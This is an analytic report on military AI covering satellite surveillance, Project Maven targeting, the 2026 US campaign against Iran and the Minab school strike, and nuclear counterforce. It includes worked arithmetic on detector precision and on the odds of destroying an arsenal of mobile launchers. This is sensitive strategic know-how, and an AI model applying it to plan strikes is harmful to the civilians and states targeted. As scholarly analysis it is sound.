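# Military AI and its effects on surveillance, the offence–defence balance and nuclear command

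## Background: surveillance, the offence–defence balance and nuclear deterrence

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for tasks that would otherwise need human perception or judgement, such as spotting a vehicle in a satellite photograph, steering a drone or ranking possible targets. This software has improved so much over the past decade that military analysts have begun to ask whether it will disturb the conditions that keep heavily armed states from fighting one another. Much of the debate concerns three of these conditions: forces can usually hide from an opponent, attacking is often harder than defending, and leaders keep deliberate control over their nuclear weapons, with some time to think before using them.

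### Written rules and learned patterns

Militaries have automated parts of their work for decades, mostly with rules that people wrote down in advance. In missile early warning, for example, rule-based software identifies the launch and trajectory of a ballistic missile from the readings of space- or ground-based sensors, then passes the result to human operators to check (Mishra and Reiner, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, 2025). Nuclear planners have valued the predictability of such software. The same input always produces the same output, and an engineer can read the rules to find out why.

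*How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) describes a more ambitious attempt from the late 1980s. The Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment, a US research project, tried to use expert systems, which apply specialists' stored knowledge to new cases, to turn reconnaissance data into plans for nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union's mobile missiles. B-2 bomber crews would have carried out the strikes. The AI of the time struggled with this kind of work.

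Deep learning replaces hand-written rules with a neural network, a large set of simple calculations arranged in layers. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each calculation influences the next. To train a network to recognise tanks, engineers feed it thousands of labelled photographs. The network predicts a label for each one, and a training program measures the error and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After enough repetitions, the network can classify photographs that were not in the training set. However, engineers cannot easily tell from the weights how the network recognises a tank.

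Deep learning suits inputs that are too messy for written rules, such as images, speech, engine noise and radio signals. But it depends on the examples it learned from, so a network trained on desert photographs may fail in a snowy forest. An opponent can also try to fool it. Every detector has a false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags. Even a low rate can overwhelm the user. At 1 per cent, a detector that checks 100,000 ordinary trucks will flag about 1,000 of them.

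In 2025, Mishra and Reiner described newer AI systems that plan and carry out long sequences of work with little supervision. But they wrote that the AI that states were adding to nuclear command was still narrow, meaning each program did one limited task.

### Surveillance and the kill chain

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) means collecting and interpreting information about an opponent's forces. Collection has become far cheaper. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) compares two generations of commercial imaging satellite. A French SPOT satellite of the late 1980s weighed 1,800 kilograms, cost $200 million and resolved details about 10 metres across, and a pair of them could photograph a given place once a day. A current SkySat weighs 110 kilograms, costs less than $5 million and resolves half a metre, and the 21 in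 orbit pass over a given place six times a day on average. Human analysts cannot closely examine all the images such fleets send down, which is a large part of why deep learning appeals to intelligence agencies.

ISR supplies information to the kill chain, the sequence of finding a target, deciding to strike it, striking it and assessing the result. A gain at one step helps little if the next step is slow. For example, a mobile launcher, a truck that carries, raises and fires a missile, survives by moving and hiding. If the strike comes an hour after the launcher is photographed, the launcher may have gone.

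Software can be part of the chain without firing anything. A decision-support system, for example, gathers and ranks information or options for a human who decides. The typical danger of such systems is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Where a machine can act by itself, specialists distinguish between a human in the loop, who must approve each action, and a human on the loop, who can only stop an action that the machine has begun.

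### Why an advantage for attackers makes war likelier

The offence–defence balance is how easy or cheap it is to attack successfully compared with defending successfully. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of it in 1978. He started from the security dilemma, in which a state that arms to make itself safer usually makes its neighbours less safe, even if it has no wish to attack them. Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two questions about the balance.

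One question about the offence–defence balance is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces. If 50 cents is enough and one side adds $100 million of weapons, the other can restore its security with $50 million, the first needs only $25 million in reply, and the arms race dies down. If offsetting a dollar costs two dollars, each reply is larger than the last.

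Jervis's other question is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to strike first or to wait. Where striking first brings a large advantage, a crisis is dangerous even between two states that both prefer peace, because each knows that the other is also tempted to move early. He also argued that, over time, states that expect wars to be short and profitable for the winner keep large forces ready, sign up allies in advance and read ambiguous behaviour as hostile. Later theorists built on these ideas, arguing for instance that easy conquest tempts opportunists and also drives insecure states to expand in self-defence.

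Beliefs about the offence–defence balance can be as damaging as the balance itself. In 1914 most European decision-makers expected a quick war that the attacker would win, so they rushed to mobilise. But trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis wrote that if the governments had known this beforehand, they would have rushed to man their own trenches.

The example also shows how hard the balance is to judge. Early analyses of the 1973 Arab–Israeli war concluded that cheap anti-tank and anti-aircraft missiles had returned the advantage to the defence, but closer study soon undermined that conclusion. Most weapons can be used for both attack and defence. In 1940, German tanks broke through the French front, and a well-placed French armoured reserve could have cut them off. Critics of the theory object that its users have never agreed on a definition and that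 nobody can measure the balance. In response, Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* defines the balance as the cost of the forces that an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces that the defender has deployed. A ratio of three means that the attacker must outspend the defender three to one. The definition is clear enough, but anyone who applies it to a new weapon still has to estimate how a hypothetical war would go. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe have also argued that the balance can shift simply because both sides invest more.

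### Deterrence and the survival of nuclear forces

Nuclear weapons are an odd case in this theory. Jervis argued that their effect is closer to that of a defensive advantage, even though nobody can reliably defend a country against them. An attacker who will suffer a devastating reply gains nothing by attacking, so both sides can be fairly secure at once. This is deterrence by retaliation, and it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. Jervis thought this ability was cheap to keep, because a state could cancel whatever a rival spent on destroying its weapons by spending much less on protecting them.

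A counterforce attack targets an opponent's nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, rather than its cities. States have guarded against such attacks mainly by hardening (putting missiles in reinforced silos and bunkers) and concealment (hiding missiles and moving them on trucks and in submarines). Large and varied arsenals provide some further protection.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), argue that both protections, hardening and concealment, are weakening. They estimate that a warhead from a US submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985, and that better guidance had since raised the figure to about 90 per cent. One warhead fired at each of 200 silos would on average have left 182 standing in 1985, and would leave 20 at the newer accuracy. A second warhead for each silo would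 reduce the 20 to about 2, if the failures were independent. Hardening alone therefore no longer offers much safety against a well-equipped attacker, so concealment matters more. Lieber and Press accept that finding concealed forces remains a major challenge, but they expect better sensors to make hiding steadily harder, especially for weaker states with small arsenals. Their view of the future differs from Jervis's on this point.

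Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first or to race to build more weapons. Geist and Lohn point out that its components conflict. The threat of an immediate and overwhelming reply is the best deterrent to a surprise attack, but it is least desirable in a tense crisis, when leaders are moving forces to send signals and may misread one another.

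A state that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive an attack can also adopt launch on warning, which means firing them after it detects an incoming attack but before the attack lands. The missiles then do not need to survive the attack, but leaders must decide within minutes, using sensor data, and cannot reverse the decision.

Such a decision relies on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, people, procedures and links that states use to warn of nuclear attack and to order and release nuclear weapons. NC3 includes satellites that detect the hot exhaust of a rising missile, ground radars, command posts, the leaders with authority to order a launch, and the links that carry the order to silos, submarines and aircraft.

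### How sensing, attack and command connect

Surveillance affects the offence–defence balance, which in turn affects nuclear deterrence. Better sensing, if it can follow mobile launchers and submarines, exposes forces that relied on concealment. This favours the attacker, because a first strike might then destroy most of the weapons needed to retaliate. A state that fears such a strike may try to react faster by adopting launch on warning, by passing authority to fire down to field commanders, as the Soviet Perimeter system would have done in a war, or by handing more of the warning and planning to software. Each of these leaves less time to discover that an alarm was false. Geist and Lohn see some of these effects in Russian behaviour. Russia once expected to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones, but it has since reinvested in a heavy silo-based missile, the Sarmat,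 apparently because it feared that the United States would learn to track the mobile missiles. The Sarmat's silo would probably not survive an attack unaided, which gives Russia a reason to fire before the attack arrives.

Several steps in this chain may not happen. Fetter and Sankaran note that the technologies that could expose nuclear forces may also offer new ways to deceive an opponent. They also note that large constellations of small satellites could replace the few big ones that warning and communication now depend on, which would make command systems harder to destroy. A state that feels exposed can also spend money on hiding its forces better instead of changing its launch procedures.

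According to Geist and Lohn, a tracking system can alarm a rival even if it doesn't work, as long as it looks capable, and one that nearly works might be more dangerous than one that does.

### The first studies, 2015 to 2020

Strategy scholars took up these questions only recently. Two early writers, Kareem Ayoub and Kenneth Payne, predicted that AI would very soon disrupt existing balances of power. Payne (2015) added in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command* that battlefield machines would decide too quickly for senior commanders to supervise them, and that pausing to consult a human would be a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines did not pause.

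Geist and Lohn's study came out of three workshops that the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, held in 2017. The participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could severely damage strategic stability by 2040, but disagreed about how and why. Some thought AI could never track hidden launchers because the data were too poor, others feared systems that barely worked, and a third group expected opponents to trick any system that was built.

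Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compared AI to electricity or the combustion engine, describing it as an enabling technology with many uses rather than a specific weapon. Horowitz also noted that little systematic academic work existed at the time. James Johnson's *Artificial Intelligence & Future Warfare* (2019) suggested that AI might reorder the balance of power, especially between the United States and China.

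The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) covered the nuclear side of the subject in a series of volumes, ending with *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020). SIPRI reported that all the nuclear-armed states had by then made military AI a priority, but none had been open about its role in their nuclear forces, so any account of when and how they would use it was speculative.

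The comparison with electricity has lasted. Black (2026), in *Strategic Implications of Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, also treats AI as a family of general-purpose technologies. He thinks it could alter the offence–defence balance and increase strategic instability. But he expects its effect on the balance of power to depend on the organisation, culture and doctrine of the forces that adopt it, as well as on the technology.

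## How AI turns surveillance data into targets

Deep learning appealed to intelligence agencies because they had far more imagery than their analysts could review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a US satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. The estimate appears in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some US drones filmed around the clock, but nobody watched the footage.

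The US military now uses AI to search this imagery and in most later steps of targeting, from combining sources to checking the damage after a strike.

### Collection and detection

Surveillance data includes photographs, satellite radar images, radio and radar emissions picked up by other sensors, and documents and reports from intelligence agencies. Radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud.

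Detection software then searches the images. It typically cuts a large image into small tiles, scores each tile on how likely it is to contain an object such as a tank, and flags the tiles that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more tanks but also wrongly flags more tractors. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson describes two jobs that the software already does well. Change detection compares a new image with earlier ones of the same place and marks the differences. Object monitoring follows a vehicle or ship from one image to the next. Pierson used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles satellite imagery for the US government.

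Targeting needs finer distinctions than most other intelligence work. An analyst tracking a troop build-up may only need to know that an object is a tank. Pierson notes that before a strike it can matter legally and politically whether the tank is a T-72 or a T-90, and a network can learn that difference only from many carefully labelled images of both.

### Why most alarms can be false

Military targets are rare compared with everything else in a landscape, so even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose an air force cuts its images of a region into 1,000,000 tiles, 50 of which hold a missile launcher. Its detector finds 45 of the 50 launchers, a recall of 90 per cent. Its false-alarm rate is 0.1 per cent, so it also flags about 1,000 of the other 999,950 tiles. The analysts receive about 1,045 alarms, of which 45 are right. The detector's precision, the share of its alarms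 that are right, is therefore about 4 per cent.

The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The base rate is the share of tiles that hold a launcher, here 0.00005. When the base rate is this low, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate, and better recall hardly helps.

| Detector | Launchers found | False alarms | Precision |
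|---|---|---|---|
| Recall 90%, false-alarm rate 0.1% | 45 | about 1,000 | 4% |
| Recall raised to 100% | 50 | about 1,000 | 5% |
| False-alarm rate cut to 0.01% | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| Original detector, plus a second sensor of the same quality that checks each alarm | about 40 | about 1 | 98% |

The last row shows why armed forces want to combine sensors, but it assumes that the two sensors make unrelated mistakes. In practice, they often make the same ones. For example, a fuel truck of the right length may look like a launcher on both camera and radar. The second check also wrongly rules out a few real launchers.

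The same detector would be much more precise in a region where launchers were more common. If 5,000 of the tiles held launchers, about 82 per cent of its alarms would be right. Engineers who test a detector on images full of military vehicles will therefore overestimate its precision over a whole country. This error matters most in the search for hidden nuclear launchers, which are few and spread over large areas.

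Whether 4 per cent is good enough depends on what the alarms are for. If an analyst needs 30 seconds per tile, checking all million tiles would take more than 8,000 hours, while checking the 1,045 alarms would take about nine hours. The detector is therefore excellent for showing analysts where to look, but using it to trigger a weapon would be disastrous.

Public figures on real detectors are scarce and somewhat old. Maven, the main US system, correctly identified objects about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. These figures can't be used in the formula above because a single percentage doesn't separate missed objects from false alarms. The software's confidence scores can also mislead. In 2021, an experimental US Air Force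 targeting program was right about 25 per cent of the time in realistic conditions, though its reported confidence was 90 per cent, a failure the general in charge blamed on the training data.

### From detection to strike

The next step is fusion, or combining data from different sources about the same place or object. A blurry shape under trees is more likely to be a military target if a military radio is transmitting from the same spot. Before fusion software, analysts consulted separate terminals and sometimes carried printouts between them. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its early years, told an interviewer that his staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. By 2024 the Maven installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources.

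After an object is confirmed, military staff still have to designate it as a target. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes the American procedure, based on an account by the journalist Shashank Joshi. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, together with a no-strike list of places such as schools. A specialist matches the targets with weapons, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and the operations staff use the plan to write orders for individual units.

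Software now speeds up several of these steps. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can use it to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. For each target, an algorithm compares the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, then proposes a ranked list of options. The user can order the strike from the same screen. Afterwards, the software reviews the damage reports and can produce a new target list within minutes.

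A person must approve each strike. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets, and Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, repeated in March 2026 that humans would always make the final decision. But an officer who sees only the fused surveillance data has few independent ways to check it and may trust it too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. The value of the approval depends largely on how much time and outside information the officer has.

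### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, launched Project Maven in 2017, at first only to train neural networks to find vehicles and other objects in drone video. Google was an early supplier of the technology. More than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, and the company declined to renew the contract (Pigman, 2026, *AI at war*). Palantir, which makes software for combining data, took over as the main contractor.

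The project grew into a full targeting system through Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises run by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reconstructs this history from interviews and a visit to one exercise. Soldiers practised everything from finding a target to firing live rounds at it, and engineers revised the software in 90-day cycles. When soldiers noticed that the software's detection got worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it.

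Probasco also reported that a targeting cell of about 20 people using the Maven Smart System matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell had more than 2,000 staff and is widely considered the most efficient in US history. Writers on military AI often repeat this comparison.

The comparison measures how many people the army needs for a given level of targeting performance. It doesn't measure accuracy, since Probasco gives no count of wrong targets for either cell. The new cell worked in exercises, while the older one worked in a war, where the enemy hides and communications fail. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of AI. Some of the reduction in staff presumably came from putting satellite data and approval requests into one program, which would have helped even without AI.

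Army leaders told Probasco they hoped firing units would eventually make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. If a cell of 20 did this, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time, assuming nobody in the cell did anything else.

In late 2024 Palantir began supplying large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to classified US networks. Maven used Anthropic's Claude. CSIS describes Claude's role as answering questions in ordinary language, suggesting courses of action and finding patterns across thousands of detections. Defense One calls Claude an add-on that does not itself recommend targets, and points out that Maven's detection and damage assessment predate language models. Air Force Times, however, reported that Claude ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

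An unnamed NGA official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. These are the best-known estimates of how much AI speeds up targeting, but CSIS cites no measurement to support them.

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out because the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Claude and signed agreements with OpenAI, Google and SpaceX. Maven has kept growing. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and in March 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a permanent programme with its own budget.

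### The 2026 campaign against Iran

Maven's largest test so far began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and about 13,000 in 38 days, an average of roughly 340 a day. The White House said the targets included over 2,000 command sites, 1,500 air-defence sites and 1,450 industrial sites. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the whole operation had used Maven.

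Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* reports Pentagon figures showing that use of Maven rose month on month by 38 per cent on unclassified networks and 89 per cent on classified ones. The peak daily number of tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, rose to about 45 times its earlier level and at one point reached roughly 20 billion. Military staff clearly relied heavily on the software, but the figures don't show how much of this work was targeting and how much was drafting reports, and the Pentagon declined to give examples.

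Cooper said that AI tools could do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. CSIS described the first day's total as ten times what the United States could have struck before Maven, but did not explain the estimate. Cooper called the opening nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That ratio is much smaller, although scale and number of targets are different measures.

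Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, estimated in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) that the United States and Israel together hit about 4,000 targets in the first 100 hours of their bombing campaign in Iran. The US-led coalition against Islamic State took six months to hit 3,000. Airwars warns that one target may take several strikes and one strike may use several bombs, so such comparisons are rough.

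AI is only one possible cause of this pace; preparation and the number of aircraft and missiles in range also matter. The United States had been compiling lists of fixed Iranian sites for decades. Former officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets rather than known buildings. If they are right, AI probably contributed less to choosing targets on the first day than the total suggests, and more in later weeks as the prepared lists ran down. After three weeks, US forces were still hitting 300 to 500 targets a day.

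Israel's experience fits this explanation. The Israeli magazine +972 reported that before October 2023 the air force ran out of worthwhile targets when it struck 100 to 200 a day, and that an AI system called Habsora ("The Gospel") then let it find new ones much faster. AI may therefore matter most because it lets an air force keep up a high rate of strikes for longer. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, and the strike totals alone are not enough to settle the question.

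A count of targets is also a poor measure of military success. Joshi complains that the campaign showed operational excellence without a clear account of how destroying all these targets would achieve the war's aims.

### The Minab school strike

On the first morning of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026) has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. President Donald Trump blamed Iran, but Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2026) reported that the open-source evidence pointed to a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States had in this war.

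On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported that a US military inquiry had preliminarily found the United States responsible and blamed outdated targeting data. The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, but it was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which supplied the data, still listed it as part of the base.

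The disagreement is about why nobody corrected the data and whether AI played any part. Albergotti's sources blame people. They say the base was a fixed target on a list that human analysts had built over many years, and reviewers who rechecked it shortly before the strike had no reason to be suspicious unless they compared new images with old ones. Change-detection software might have detected the new wall and separate entrance, and a web search would have found the school. Officials likewise told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

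Defense One puts more weight on speed, arguing that Maven let planners choose targets faster than they could verify them. Klare goes further, saying that Central Command's preliminary assessment found the school was on an AI-generated list that humans had not supervised properly. That claim conflicts with what Albergotti's sources said about where the list came from.

An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, according to a later *Los Angeles Times* investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends on manual entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the record. US doctrine also includes an optional check on the underlying intelligence,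 but it is unclear whether anyone requested it.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relayed a more damaging account that three sources gave CNN in July. They said that the Pentagon's target-development software had itself displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Both accounts may be true, since the 2019 note concerned the school and the warnings concerned the age of the data. Commanders could not easily have known about the problem if only the note existed, but if the software also displayed warnings, they could have known and went ahead.

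Staff cuts may have made such mistakes more likely. Lawfare reports that the Pentagon under President Joe Biden hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm, and argues that the Minab strike was the kind of error these staff were meant to prevent. Shortly before the war, the Pentagon cut the workforce of its civilian-protection centre by about 90 per cent and Central Command's civilian-casualty team from ten people to one. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions.

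The full military inquiry might resolve some of this. Members of Congress say the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held on to it, according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. On 24 July the US senator Tim Kaine wrote to the defence secretary to ask when the Pentagon would release it, and why the school had stayed on the list for years after an analyst questioned it (Kaine, 2026).

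The 2019 note makes it likely that people added the site to US target files years before Maven acquired language models. It is still unclear whether software ranked the site or passed it along in 2026, and whether the pace that software made possible discouraged people from checking.

The link to AI is firmer in some earlier US strikes in Iraq. An American official said the military had used computer vision to locate possible threats for those strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, but the admission does not show that a software error caused it.

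### Commercial and Chinese systems

A state can now do some of this work without its own satellites. In the week before the war and during its first days, the Shanghai company MizarVision posted annotated satellite images of US forces on social media. According to the aviation news outlet FlightGlobal, the company operates no satellites. It uses AI to pick out aircraft, ships and missile batteries in images taken by others.

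On 27 February, about a day before the attack, a MizarVision post showed 11 F-22 fighters at Ovda air base in Israel. MizarVision also located radar aircraft at a Saudi base and Patriot air-defence batteries around al-Udeid in Qatar, the largest US base in the region. It combined imagery with public flight-tracking data to follow a patrol aircraft from Bahrain to the part of the Arabian Sea where the carrier *Abraham Lincoln* was sailing.

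Iran later attacked several of the places in the posts, but FlightGlobal found it unclear whether it had used the posts to do so. Iran would already have known where the large air bases were. The posts would have been more useful for showing which aircraft were parked there on a given day, or where the batteries around a base stood. The origin of the images is disputed. A Chinese research group said most came from American and European companies, while the US firm Vantor, formerly Maxar Intelligence, said it sells nothing to Chinese buyers.

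The Chinese military has much larger ambitions than this. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop et al., 2026), a RAND study, reviewed more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals with ties to the People's Liberation Army (PLA). China's leader, Xi Jinping, describes the PLA's modernisation as a progression from mechanisation, through the spread of information technology, to "intelligentization", in which AI manages the resulting flood of data. Many of the articles call for AI at every step of the kill chain, where it would combine information across domains, coordinate multiple agents, and move and process data faster. One general wrote that intelligent combat systems could make "instant kills" possible.

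The PLA writers openly complain of scarce data, inadequate algorithms and commanders who do not understand AI. They also worry about hidden backdoors in software and "information cocoons" that could distort decisions. But Wang and colleagues found that they rarely discuss escalation or losing control of AI, both of which Western writers discuss often.

These articles are better evidence of what Chinese officers want than of what their forces can do. Wang and colleagues caution that academic articles may not represent what the PLA does in practice, and they found only a handful of reported applications to compare them with. Pierson may still be right to warn that rivals of the United States are already building AI sensing directly into command and control.

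### What limits these systems

The Minab case illustrates a common weakness of targeting software: it can only use the data it can reach. In 2026, CSET studied two other military processes, ammunition resupply and the three-day cycle in which US planners prepare each day's air missions. In both, the main obstacle to using AI was access to data rather than the software. Individual units kept much of the necessary information in PowerPoint slides or in spreadsheets of their own design.

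Data that the software can reach may still be out of date. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some US target data was 10 or 20 years old, according to the investigation summarised by The Decoder. A fusion system that treats such a record as current will pass the error on to every later step, and the user will see the old record on the same map as a drone image from that morning. Some targeting experts want software to check each target against public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a human. This check would probably have flagged the Minab school, but it would be less useful for sites that do not appear on public maps.

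The detectors also go out of date. Opponents modify their vehicles and camouflage them in new ways, so engineers need new labelled images to retrain the networks. Pierson writes that secrecy rules often prevent developers from seeing those images, and that approval procedures can freeze a model at the version that passed its tests. Pierson blames these institutional barriers more than technical shortcomings for the technology's slow spread.

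In *From Data to Victory*, Grossman and Goldman (2026) see a more basic problem, which is that warfare offers little high-quality data compared with computer programming. Language models became good at writing code partly because the internet holds a great deal of it and a machine can easily check whether it works. A wrong judgement about a target, by contrast, may go unnoticed for a long time, particularly if the only later check is whether the building was destroyed.

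Human review can catch some of these errors if the reviewers know where to look. *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study for the US Air Force, argues that analysts who understand the limits of a system's training data can anticipate its mistakes. But it also warns that analysts may lose their skills as software takes over routine work, and advises the air force to plan training to counter this.

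## Whether AI can find mobile missiles and submarines

Many of the American targets in Iran were buildings that had stood for decades. A state that wanted to disarm a nuclear rival would also have to find missile trucks and submarines, whose crews train to hide. It would need to destroy nearly all of them at about the same time, because the rival could retaliate against the attacker's cities with just a few.

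Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argued that technology was making an attack on an enemy's nuclear forces feasible. They based this partly on the accuracy of modern warheads against silos and partly on better sensing. Their Belfer Center summary recalls that the US-led coalition struggled to find Iraq's mobile missiles in 1991. The United States now has better radar satellites, drones and unattended ground sensors for this task, and can pass the results to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press also point out that the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea during parts of the Cold War. They advise Washington to improve its counterforce weapons and avoid cutting its nuclear arsenal.

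*The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the US think tank FPRI, likewise describes a growing ability to attack other states' nuclear forces, even mobile ones. But Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, replied that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for their claim as it applied to American missile submarines.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose that a state has N launchers, and that an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. Then:

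average number of survivors = N × (1 − p)

chance that none survives = p^N

If an attack has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, an arsenal of 20 will have one survivor on average, and the chance that none survive is about 36 per cent. An arsenal of 100 will have five survivors on average, and the chance that none survive is 0.6 per cent. Small arsenals are therefore much more likely to be wiped out than large ones, even if each launcher is equally hard to find.

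A p of 95 per cent is already demanding, because the attacker has to locate the launcher, track it until a weapon arrives, and then destroy it. If these three steps are independent, each must succeed more than 98 per cent of the time. An attacker who wanted a 90 per cent chance of destroying every launcher would need a p of about 99.5 per cent against 20 launchers and 99.9 per cent against 100.

Real failures are often not independent. Software that fails to recognise one launcher under a new kind of camouflage net will probably miss every launcher under such a net. The US Patriot missile-defence system failed in a similar way in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Fetter and Sankaran, its designers had prepared it for an advanced missile, but Iraq's missiles broke up in flight and the debris confused the tracking software. Engineers had to make eleven changes to the software before Patriot could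 work against these missiles.

Such correlated errors can raise the chance of destroying every launcher, even if the average chance of destroying each one stays the same. Suppose the attacker's system has a 90 per cent chance of working well, in which case it destroys each launcher with a probability of 99 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance of containing a hidden flaw that cuts this probability to 59 per cent. The average is still 95 per cent, but the chance of destroying all 20 launchers rises from 36 per cent with independent errors to 74 per cent, and the chance of destroying all 100 rises from 0.6 to 33 per cent.

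Correlation therefore makes both a perfect strike and a disastrous one more likely. If the flaw is present, about 8 of the 20 launchers survive, or 41 of the 100. The attacker can't easily check for the flaw beforehand because, as Fetter and Sankaran note, opponents may not practise with all their countermeasures in peacetime.

Missile defence can make up for an imperfect strike by shooting down missiles fired from the surviving launchers. The United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 per cent chance of success, according to the blogger pimpale in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* If the attacker fires four interceptors at each missile, and their failures are independent, each missile has about a 4 per cent chance of getting through. The table gives the chance that no missile reaches the attacker, assuming one single-warhead missile per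 launcher and an average p of 95 per cent.

| Case | 20 launchers | 100 launchers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures, no missile defence | 36% | 0.6% |
| Correlated failures, no missile defence | 74% | 33% |
| Independent failures, one interceptor per missile | 63% | 10% |
| Independent failures, four interceptors per missile | 96% | 81% |

The last row shows why states worry about a rival's missile defences even when those defences could never stop a full attack. A defence that would fail against 100 missiles may still be able to stop five.

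But it works only if the first strike goes well. If a hidden flaw left 41 launchers intact, 44 interceptors would allow barely one shot at each missile, and about 18 missiles would get through. The surviving launchers could also fire weapons that avoid the interceptors. Fetter and Sankaran write that America's large-area defences can't hit anything below about 100 kilometres, while hypersonic glide vehicles, which detach from a rocket and glide through the upper atmosphere, fly at 40 to 50 kilometres.

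In the first row, an attacker facing 20 launchers still has a 64 per cent chance of suffering at least one nuclear strike. The calculation doesn't show how much risk an attacker would accept. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from the Japanese defence research institute NIDS, says optimists in this debate often argue that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly.

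### Recognising a launcher

Large fixed sites are the easiest targets to find in satellite images. An air base is much bigger than any vehicle, and because it doesn't move, a month-old image may be almost as useful as a new one. A mobile launcher is a single vehicle that may be in a tunnel or shed when the satellite passes, and even a clear image of it soon goes out of date.

Launchers are also rare among ordinary traffic. Fetter and Sankaran cite an estimate that wrongly flagging 0.01 per cent of other vehicles could produce about 100 false targets for each real launcher. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a launcher that outwardly looked like a common articulated lorry. Analysts could not have distinguished it from the hundreds of thousands of other lorries on Soviet roads, even in the best satellite images.

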